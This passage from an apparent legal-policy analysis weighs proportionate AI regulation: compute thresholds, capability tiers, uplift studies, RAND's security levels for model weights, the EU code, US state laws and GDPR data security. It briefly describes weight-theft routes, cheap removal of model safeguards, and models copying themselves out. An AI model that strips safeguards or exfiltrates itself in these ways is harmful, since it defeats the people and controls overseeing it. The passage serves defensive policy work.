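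A compute threshold can also miss capable models. The same essay notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported marginal training cost of $5.576 million, approached the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 on several benchmarks. Outside estimates put its training compute at roughly a third of the EU threshold and GPT-4's at about twice the threshold. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, widens the gap between compute and capability, and the state laws do not mention the computation that went into the stronger model. The California legislature warned in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Compute is probably an even worse guide to a specific danger, such as help with pathogens, than to general ability, because that danger also depends on what the training data contained.

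Regulators still use compute for its practical advantages. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, the statute requires it to consider whether developers can know in advance that a law covers them, whether the rule is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Counting operations does well on all three, but capability tests do badly on the first because nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet.

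A threshold's errors matter less when someone can correct them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the EU threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not present one. The state laws do not allow this. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the EU threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission's text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25. Six days later, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules could now be enforced.

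### Capability tiers

Capability tiers tie a developer's duties to what its model can do. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU code, developers must define measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a model at the top of the scale could keep improving without triggering stronger protection. Developers must also describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far.

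Samwald and colleagues add a safety margin that must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. For example, suppose a developer's tier begins when 20% of novices complete a dangerous task with the model's help. If the developer's past tests have understated such results by about five percentage points, it should act at 15%.

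Because developers write their own tiers and mostly run their own tests, two companies may draw the line in different places. The code requires them to justify their choices and show the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks. This helps, but the AI Office still has to judge each scale separately, a problem that a statute with a single number avoids.

The two triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives. Compute can determine who has to run the tests, and the results can determine how much protection the weights need. This also helps meet the necessity requirement, since a developer whose model turns out to be harmless pays for testing but not for armed guards. Some testing must happen before training ends, because a thief can copy half-trained weights. The code therefore calls for lighter checks during development, for instance each time training compute passes a set amount.

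### What a model adds

Marginal risk is the expected harm if people have the model minus the expected harm if they have only the tools they could get anyway. Suppose that ten groups try to make a weapon, that each has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it, and that a success kills 1,000 people. The model raises expected deaths from 100 to 300, so the marginal risk is 200 deaths. If the model also leads ten more groups to try, expected deaths rise to 600 and the marginal risk to 500. Experiments can roughly estimate how much the model raises the chance of success, but they cannot show how many groups will try.

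The result also depends on what the regulator counts as available. The state laws disregard information that people can get elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to an open-weight model that gives the same answers. The EU code's security rules, by contrast, exempt a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Case B would therefore be exempt from them even if its compute were above the threshold.

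Including existing models in the baseline can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each open-weight release is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release adds much, but the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. A regulator can guard against this by also comparing new models with the tools available on a fixed date.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing a model's test scores with those of people. The EU code requires developers to report how results compare with human baselines where these exist. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of the open-weight model gpt-oss and pointed out that a model's classification as dangerous could depend on one test, ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. Models had already passed the baseline on the other three biology evaluations. METR recommended more checks on ProtocolQA,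 and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations.

OpenAI also tested marginal risk directly. Its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might, and the company concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level on its own scale. It also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most evaluations at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without such tuning. The outside review matters because OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion.

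Test scores measure what a model knows, but the aim in Case A concerns what people can do with it, which an uplift study measures more directly. Researchers randomly divide untrained people into two groups, give one the internet and the other the internet plus the model, and count how many in each complete a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. For Case A, a third group using the best open-weight model would show how much the stolen model adds to what people could do with one they can download. Participants should use a version of the model without its refusals, since a thief would remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users can do this with open-weight models.

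Small uplift studies can mislead. If 1 of 50 people succeeds without the model and 6 of 50 succeed with it, the model appears to raise the success rate sixfold. Yet if the model made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear by chance about one time in nine. A regulator who relied on such a study would have a weak case under strict review, and a similar study that found no effect would be equally weak evidence for a developer.

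### How much testing a regulator may demand

A duty to run these tests is itself a burden, so it also has to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out how the EU version of the principle applies to such a duty. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which would demand the tests, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

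In this account, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in the model's ability, relate to the specific danger, and follow sound measurement practice. An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as informative and less burdensome, including both money and intrusion into the developer's business. The balancing step then weighs the information against the burden, taking into account how risky the model already seems and how large the developer is.

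They illustrate this with three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the pieces of code where testers have planted a flaw. A model that fails with so much help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. Each test is the cheapest way to get some level of information, so all three pass the necessity test, and the choice between them depends on the balancing test.

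Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with simple tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. For the university consortium in Case B, testing could stop if the model failed the simple tests. The company in Case A already has signs of danger and would go straight to demanding tests, including an uplift study. The scheme depends on testers drawing out the model's best performance, since a failure caused by poor prompting would end the inquiry too early.

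Mougan and colleagues offer an order of steps that a court can follow, and a regulator who began with the most expensive test for every developer would have trouble justifying that choice. The article does not specify where a regulator should stop. Mougan and colleagues concede that researchers still have to establish how much information is enough and when two evaluations count as equally informative, and that the final choice involves a value judgement.

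Open-weight developers have mostly not supplied the evidence needed for a comparison with downloadable models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all of the paper's criteria for proportional evaluation (PE1 to PE4), and most met none. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), most technical reports for leading open-weight models omit tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and gpt-oss is the only such model known to have had adversarial fine-tuning tests reported before its release.

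A regulator therefore cannot take the baseline for Case A from published reports, because they rarely show what the best downloadable models can do once someone has removed their safeguards. But it can download those models and test them without the developers' permission, as anyone may. Removing the safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so most of the expense would be in the uplift study.

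## Choosing a level of security for model weights

Once a regulator has evidence that a model adds to a danger, it has to decide how strongly the developer must protect the weights. This depends on who might try to steal them, since a password and a locked door would stop a curious student but not an intelligence service. Most proposals start from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), a US research institute that interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their people, skills, time and money, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop most operations by the attacker class with the same number.

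### Five levels and five attackers

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
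| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights even while in use |
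| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold between SL1 and SL2, but a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3 and again between SL4 and SL5. A regulator who raises a duty by one level may therefore be asking for far more than it seems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same budgets for the three lowest classes of attacker in its scenarios of AI-assisted crime, ranging from a lone amateur extorting money over stolen data to a syndicate that floods websites with traffic.

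RAND chose the measures by listing 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee or seizing the building with soldiers. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each measure against an attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the attacks were feasible only for the top two classes, so a company defending only against criminals can leave those out. Some of the others are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

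The measures at each level depend on one another. Excellent software security does not help if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine, or if a thief can walk into the data centre. So an order to adopt one conspicuous measure, such as encryption, would achieve little at a company that lacks the rest. RAND also requires independent layers of protection, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

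The main practical difference between SL2 and SL3 is that SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3 the developer has to assume that a thief may already work there, and so has to give fewer people access to the weights and monitor how they use that access.

RAND's classes measure the ability to break in, not the ability to do harm afterwards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rates potential misusers separately on their skills in AI and in biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), nobody has yet standardised the analysis of attackers across both weapons and cyber misuse. A regulator needs to know about both abilities, because a syndicate with no interest in biology could steal the weights and sell them to a group that could not have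 stolen them itself. The security level has to match the most capable likely thief, even if the eventual user is a novice.

### How much the levels can support

RAND says its security measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that its security levels do not imply which outcome anyone needs. A regulator who copies the levels into a rule therefore has to justify choosing a particular one.

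The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others found cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

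Under the lenient EU standard, this disagreement helps the regulator, as a similar one did in the hormones case. Under strict review, a regulator who wants SL4's integrity tests for employees would have to explain why the SL3 measures, which some of RAND's experts considered sufficient, are not enough.

The definitions also lack probabilities. SL3 protection "can likely thwart" the third class of attacker, but RAND does not put a number on "likely". If it means that a single operation has a 5% chance of success, and twenty groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. RAND notes that its feasibility scores describe one operation and that many attempts raise the total risk. A widely known and valuable model will attract more attempts than an obscure one, so the same security level protects it less well.

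RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will strengthen weaker attackers. If so, a hacker with $10,000 may soon be able to do what once took a team with $1 million, and the SL2 measures will no longer stop the attackers they were meant for. A rule that refers to the attacker's staff and budget has the same weakness, because the same money buys a better attack every year.

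### Preparing for SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo has proposed a national sprint towards it in the United States. Since March 2025 a non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working on a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists data centre operators, chip providers and decision-makers at AI companies among the participants. The group's first result is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026 that sets out requirements for networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers.

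The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. It does not expect every laboratory to operate at SL5 by a fixed date. It is mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal use than for sale. Its draft therefore covers research code, the data that goes into a model and the model's outputs, as well as the weights.

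The draft concentrates on the controls that take years to prepare:

- **Buildings.** The facilities follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against the radio signals that equipment gives off. A developer has to plan this before construction.
- **Chips.** The processors must protect the model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, since their memory protection depends on a separate processor and the threat model excludes physical attacks. A customer can influence a chip's design only early on.
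- **Staff.** Five levels of sensitivity determine how deeply the company vets people and monitors their work. At the highest, unescorted entry to protected areas requires clearance, and people work there in pairs.
- **Network.** The development network has no connection to the outside. Inside it, the weights sit in smaller enclaves, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

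If the limit on outgoing data is 10 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model takes 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But the limit also blocks legitimate transfers. Companies that train one model across several sites exchange large amounts of data between them, and under the draft they would have to move anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. They also leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious examples in outside data.

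These lead times complicate the necessity test. Strictly, no developer needs SL5 protection for a model that does not exist, so an order to build that protection today looks excessive. But a regulator who waits until the model exists may only be able to stop the work while the company builds a new data centre. Requiring companies to plan sites and chip contracts early, without requiring them to operate at SL5, is much milder than either. The argument for early requirements is weaker when the preparation is expensive and would be worthless if the danger never came.

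### Commitment 6 of the EU code

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", but the safety and security chapter of the code of practice specifies what providers should do, and the European Commission accepts following it as a way to comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a provider may also use other appropriate methods if it can persuade the Commission that they work.

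Commitment 6 requires a developer to protect its model against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, from development until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Models less capable than one anybody can download are exempt. Samwald and colleagues require the developer first to write a Security Goal. The goal must list the attackers to defend against, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do soon. The developer then adopts measures that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4.

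Appendix 4 pairs each objective with one or more measures. It has five parts:

1. General security, such as multifactor authentication, email filtering and regular updates.
2. Protection of unreleased weights. The developer keeps a register of every device that holds a copy, sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices and encrypts the weights in storage and transit.
3. Control over the software through which people and programs reach the weights. The developer reviews who is authorised at least every six months and limits how much data can come out.
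4. Insider threats. The developer runs background checks on people who may obtain access to the weights, and isolates models so that they cannot copy themselves out.
5. Assurance, which means checking that the rest works, through attack exercises, outside reviews and a team that responds to alarms.

The measures in Appendix 4 come from different RAND levels. Multifactor authentication belongs to SL1, but confidential computing, which protects weights while a processor is using them, first appears at SL4, and the code qualifies it with "as appropriate". A company could therefore adopt all the measures without clearly reaching any RAND level. It must still explain in its report to the AI Office how its measures meet its Security Goal and how far they align with international standards or other guidance. The code mentions the RAND report as an example.

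Developers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For instance, the code suggests a policy on removable media to keep malware off portable devices. A laboratory could instead buy computers without USB ports and justify the swap in its report. This flexibility bears on the necessity test, because a developer who finds a cheaper way to get the same protection need not pay for the expensive one. One of the code's recitals also says that more efficient methods with equal or better results deserve wider adoption.

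A developer may also introduce the measures in stages as the model's capabilities increase, so that an early version needs less protection than the finished model. But the code does not set a minimum level of security for any capability tier, and two companies whose models are equally dangerous can set different Security Goals.

The code's proportionality language rests on Article 56 of the Act. Article 56(2)(d) requires measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks and to consider their severity and probability. The code's matching recital applies this mainly to the depth of assessment and documentation. But under another recital, developers should in many cases use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That condition is hard to satisfy, and the AI Office will probably cite it against a developer who challenges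 an expensive measure.

Article 56(5) requires reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity, so the code offers smaller firms simpler ways to comply. For example, they may give less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for help with some testing duties. These allowances rightly do not lower the security that their weights need, since a small firm's weights can be as dangerous as a large one's. A firm's small size justifies reducing its paperwork, sharing its costs or allowing it more time, but it is a weak reason for protecting its weights less well.

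Unlike the three state laws, the code also covers theft that has not yet harmed anyone. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the breach.

### Published frameworks in three US states

The state laws take a lighter approach to weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers must follow their framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million. They may redact details that would help an attacker. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take the same approach, though the duty in Illinois starts only on 1 January 2028.

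| | Who chooses the attacker to defend against? | Are there listed measures? | What can the regulator challenge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | The developer, but the goal must include insiders and non-state outsiders | Yes, with equivalents allowed | Whether the measures meet the goal and the risk is acceptable |
| California, New York, Illinois | The developer | No | Mainly whether the developer published a framework and followed it |

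No state requires a company to be able to stop a particular type of attacker. A developer in Case A's position, with revenue above the threshold, could probably comply by publishing and carrying out a plan that would stop amateurs. The state could penalise a company that promised SL3 and delivered SL2, but might have no claim against one that had promised only SL2. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less security.

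Even so, a publication duty places little burden on companies and would easily pass the necessity test as a first step. Researchers, customers and insurers can compare the published frameworks, and a legislature can see what companies consider normal before it sets a minimum. But publication alone is weak protection for a model that could help kill thousands of people, because the public cannot tell from a redacted framework whether the security measures work.

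### The levels companies set for themselves

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the level as a way to make misuse harder and protect the weights from theft. The company's policy at the time did not require ASL-3 to protect against some insiders with extensive access to the systems that process the weights, so ASL-3 was not equivalent to SL3.

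Anthropic's policy changed substantially on 24 February 2026. The first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, developers with weaker protections may set the pace.

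The table compares that version with Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The companies define their tiers differently, so the rows match only roughly.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Roughly SL2 | Controls at its "High" standard |
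| Replace scarce experts in creating new weapons | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 | No separate tier | Stop development until it has specified a "Critical" standard |
| Automate AI research | Research projects on much stronger security | Roughly SL4 | SL4 | Stop development until it has specified a "Critical" standard |

Anthropic's plan differs most from its advice in the second row. It recommends security of roughly SL4 there, depending on which attackers remain outside any credible agreement, but commits itself only to ASL-3 protections for a wider range of threats. For automated research, it promises what it calls "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had selected and started two of them by 2 April 2026.

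This is fairly good evidence for a binding rule. If a company believes a level of security is necessary but will not adopt it alone, voluntary frameworks cannot solve the problem. A duty on every frontier developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. But Anthropic has an interest in its rivals bearing the same costs, so a regulator should treat its recommendation as an informed opinion about the danger. The regulator still needs independent evidence.

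Outside assessors have found the frameworks vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only half marks for setting measurable security targets. That framework offered protection "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", the phrase Google DeepMind uses. The assessors objected to "generally aligned" and noted that RAND's own wording needs probabilities to be fully quantitative. They praised the framework for giving some reasoning behind each security measure, but wanted the same for risks from a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI's framework does not use RAND's scale, so it is harder for an outsider to compare its "High" standard with a competitor's level.

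### A list of measures or a result to achieve

A rule can require specific measures ("encrypt the weights and keep them on ten machines") or a result ("stop a criminal syndicate from copying them"). RAND observes that general frameworks for digital security have moved towards letting each organisation define its own needs. It still leans towards prescriptive rules for AI, because companies can reach very different conclusions about what robust security requires, and the public bears the consequences if one of them is wrong.

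A list of required security measures is easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a register of copies of the weights exists, and a small developer without a security department knows what to buy. A list also treats competitors alike, which would have helped the Treasury in the *Bank Mellat* case. But lists go out of date, and a determined attacker will look for whatever the list omits. A list can also require a company to buy protection against an attack that is impossible on its systems, the kind of waste the necessity test is meant to prevent.

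A rule that requires a result avoids that waste and has the legal advantage that a developer can always choose the least burdensome method. But compliance is hard to prove, since the weights may remain safe for a year only because nobody tried to take them. A regulator could hire ten professionals for several months to attack the company in the way SL3 is meant to withstand. If real attackers of that class would succeed one time in ten, a single test team would still fail nine times out of ten. The regulator would need 29 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%. At RAND's budget for this class of attacker, those attempts could cost up to $29 million. Even one realistic test would be infeasible at SL5.

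A rule that only sets a required result is too hard to verify, especially at the higher security levels, and a rule that only lists measures is too rigid. The EU code's combination of stated objectives, default measures and a right to use equivalents is better than either. Its one serious weakness is that the developer chooses which attackers it must defend against. The regulator should set a minimum attacker class for each capability tier and leave the methods to the developer. The regulator would have to defend that minimum with evidence, but a developer could no longer get a lighter duty simply by describing its attackers as weaker.

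### A level for Case A and for Case B

For Case A, the closed model that gives novices material help towards a biological weapon, SL3 fits the danger best. The regulator aimed to stop a criminal or terrorist group without state backing from copying the weights, and RAND's third attacker class includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL2 would be cheaper, and Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly that level for a comparable danger. But SL2 would not cover an employee who sells a copy, and it is designed to stop an attacker with $10,000, which a serious terrorist group could easily exceed.

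SL4 would go further than this aim can justify, because its additional measures mainly defend against state hackers. The regulator could still justify requiring SL4 if it had evidence that stolen files pass from state hackers to criminals, or if a later version of the model could replace scarce experts, which is the point at which Anthropic recommends SL4. The company should therefore identify the SL4 measures that would take longest to put in place, but it should not have to operate them yet.

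Because the model already exists, the order in which the company acts matters. RAND treats gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls, so the company should do this first, along with reducing the number of people who have access to the weights. Software that prevents bulk copying and a proper insider-threat programme will take longer. A deadline for each step would be easier to defend than a single deadline for all of SL3, and the company should be free to replace any measure with an equally strong one. Requiring more than the minimum number of test attacks would also be sensible, as this model is likely to attract many thieves.

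For Case B, the university consortium's model, the regulator should not require any security level for the weights. Anyone who might steal them could download a better model instead, and RAND excludes models whose weights don't need to be kept secret. SL1 is still good practice for the university because its network also holds unpublished work and student records. It consists mostly of updates, access controls and basic training, and none of these measures depends on the nationality of the 40 foreign doctoral students. SL2 would add guarded data centres, outside reviews and round-the-clock security staff, which would use up much of a research budget.

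The consortium would need stronger security for any model it trained that surpassed the best downloadable one in a dangerous skill. Simple capability tests at the start of each large training run would detect this at modest cost, and the university could then move that model to a better protected system while its other work continued.

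## Setting security duties for training data

A training dataset may need security because it could expose the people in it or because a model could learn something dangerous from it. Many datasets raise only one of these concerns. For example, a hospital's billing records would hurt patients if they leaked, but no model could learn to make a weapon from them.

A privacy duty should start when the data relate to people whom someone could identify, and become stricter as the data become more numerous and more sensitive. A duty based on danger should start when the data would add to what a model can do, however few people they concern. No single threshold can serve both purposes, because a list of 100,000 phone numbers is a serious privacy risk with no biological danger, while a few thousand laboratory measurements could be a serious biological danger with no privacy risk.

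### Article 32 of the GDPR

The EU's data protection regulation applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, which handle the data for them. Article 32 requires both to adopt measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk". It sets no minimum, but it lists examples, such as encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and regular testing, and names the factors that the organisation must consider.

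The state of the art means the protection available now, so the duty grows as tools improve. A hospital that chose good encryption in 2015 cannot rely on it forever, and Article 24 requires the hospital to review and update its measures.

An organisation can take implementation costs into account, but the regulation's preamble relates them to the risks and the nature of the data, so a tight budget alone is a weak excuse. A system that costs €200,000 a year would be excessive for a sports club's membership list but could be reasonable for a genome bank.

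The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing cover what the organisation does with the data. The GDPR gives genetic and health data special protection. Sending records to a contractor to train a model also creates risks that archiving them does not.

Under Article 32, the organisation has to consider the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights and freedoms, including harms such as discrimination, fraud or loss of control over their data. Its own commercial losses do not count, so the article cannot justify guarding a dataset just because a competitor wants it.

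These factors cover most of a proportionality test. The aim is to protect people from danger, the state of the art shows which measures would work, and cost is weighed against that protection. Article 32 does not mention necessity, but the organisation chooses its own measures and can pick the cheapest adequate one. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports that the Advocate General in the leading case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) advised that a court should balance the interests of the people in the dataset against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity, in line with proportionality.

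### What a breach proves

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of the National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to apply Article 32.

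*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a law journal note, describes the CJEU's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) as the first ruling to deal specifically with those requirements. The judges held that a breach alone does not show that the security was inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it, so a controller must have the chance to prove that its measures were appropriate.

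The controller must prove that its security was appropriate, at least when someone claims damages. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to show what was wrong with the security. Victims also have no access to the evidence, since an outsider cannot inspect a tax agency's servers.

National courts must first identify the risks of a breach and their likelihood and severity, then check whether the measures suit those risks in light of the factors in Article 32. The controller has some discretion, but the court must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what they achieved in practice, so a good written policy that the staff ignored would not be enough. An expert report is neither always necessary nor sufficient by itself, and a recent inspection by an independent authority may remove the need for one.

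The CJEU also held that an attack by outsiders does not automatically excuse the controller, which must still prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage. Fear of future misuse can count as damage if the national court finds it well founded. In January 2024 the Court limited this in a case about a German electronics store that had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person. It held that a purely hypothetical fear is not enough if that person never learned what was in the papers.

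This is a much closer review than the EU legislature faced in the hormones case. A regulator could enforce a duty to protect model weights in a similar way. A theft would not prove that the developer had broken the rule, but the developer would have to show that its measures suited the likely attackers. This would work best for compensation claims. Fines are harder to impose, because the CJEU had ruled nine days earlier that authorities may impose them only for intentional or negligent infringements.

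### When a model counts as personal data

A developer who deletes a dataset after training and keeps only the model is still subject to Article 32 if the weights are personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. Ireland's authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPB answered in December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

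The Board rejected any general answer on whether AI models are anonymous. Models built to reproduce information about a particular person, such as a voice model that imitates someone, are never anonymous. For other models, authorities have to decide case by case, because training can leave personal information in the weights in a mathematical form from which someone may be able to recover it.

The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through a query, intentionally or not. In assessing that likelihood, an authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the technology available. The developer can support its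 claim of anonymity with evidence that it collected little personal data, made people harder to identify, or tested the model against known attacks.

The EDPB requires authorities to consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure, as well as ordinary use. A filter that stops a chatbot from reciting someone's medical history is therefore weak evidence that the model is anonymous, because it does not protect stolen weights. Good security for the weights helps the developer's case by making such access less likely. But a developer that relies on this security to show anonymity may lose the argument if it later relaxes it.

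This test gives a regulator a reason to protect weights regardless of compute or dangerous capabilities. The university consortium's model in Case B needs no protection against misuse, because anyone can download a better one. But if the consortium had trained its model on patient records that the model could reproduce, Article 32 would apply to the weights, because the better model would not contain those records. The duty would be to protect the patients' data, and it would still give no reason to exclude the 40 foreign students.

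Courts have disagreed in copyright cases on whether a model's weights contain its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. These copyright rulings do not settle the question for personal data, but the Munich reasoning is closer to the EDPB's.

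### Pseudonymised data and the Digital Omnibus

Developers often replace names with codes before training. In September 2025, the CJEU ruled that coded data may be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people (European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board). A hospital that keeps the key to the codes still holds personal data, while a laboratory that receives only the coded records may not.

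The European Commission tried to write a version of this approach into the GDPR in November 2025 through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The member states resisted. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported in February that a draft had removed the new definition. By May, the draft had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

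The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for pseudonymisation, and would let developers train AI on sensitive data under safeguards. The privacy group noyb objects to the provisions on AI training, calling them "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Nothing has become law yet, because the European Parliament has not agreed its own position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks after a split in its largest group.

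Article 32 and the present definition of personal data still apply. If the member states prevail, more sensitive data may end up in training sets, which would make the security of those sets more important.

### Counting people in the US bulk data rule

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 32, though the health privacy law HIPAA protects patients' information against unauthorised disclosure. A newer federal rule, the Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), is triggered by the number of people in a dataset. Issued in January 2025 for national security reasons, it restricts access by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by "covered persons" such as companies based in those countries and people who mainly live there. It took effect in April 2025, and enforcement began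 on 8 July after a 90-day grace period (Epstein Becker Green, *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers*, 2025).

The thresholds fall as the data become more revealing:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomes | 100 people |
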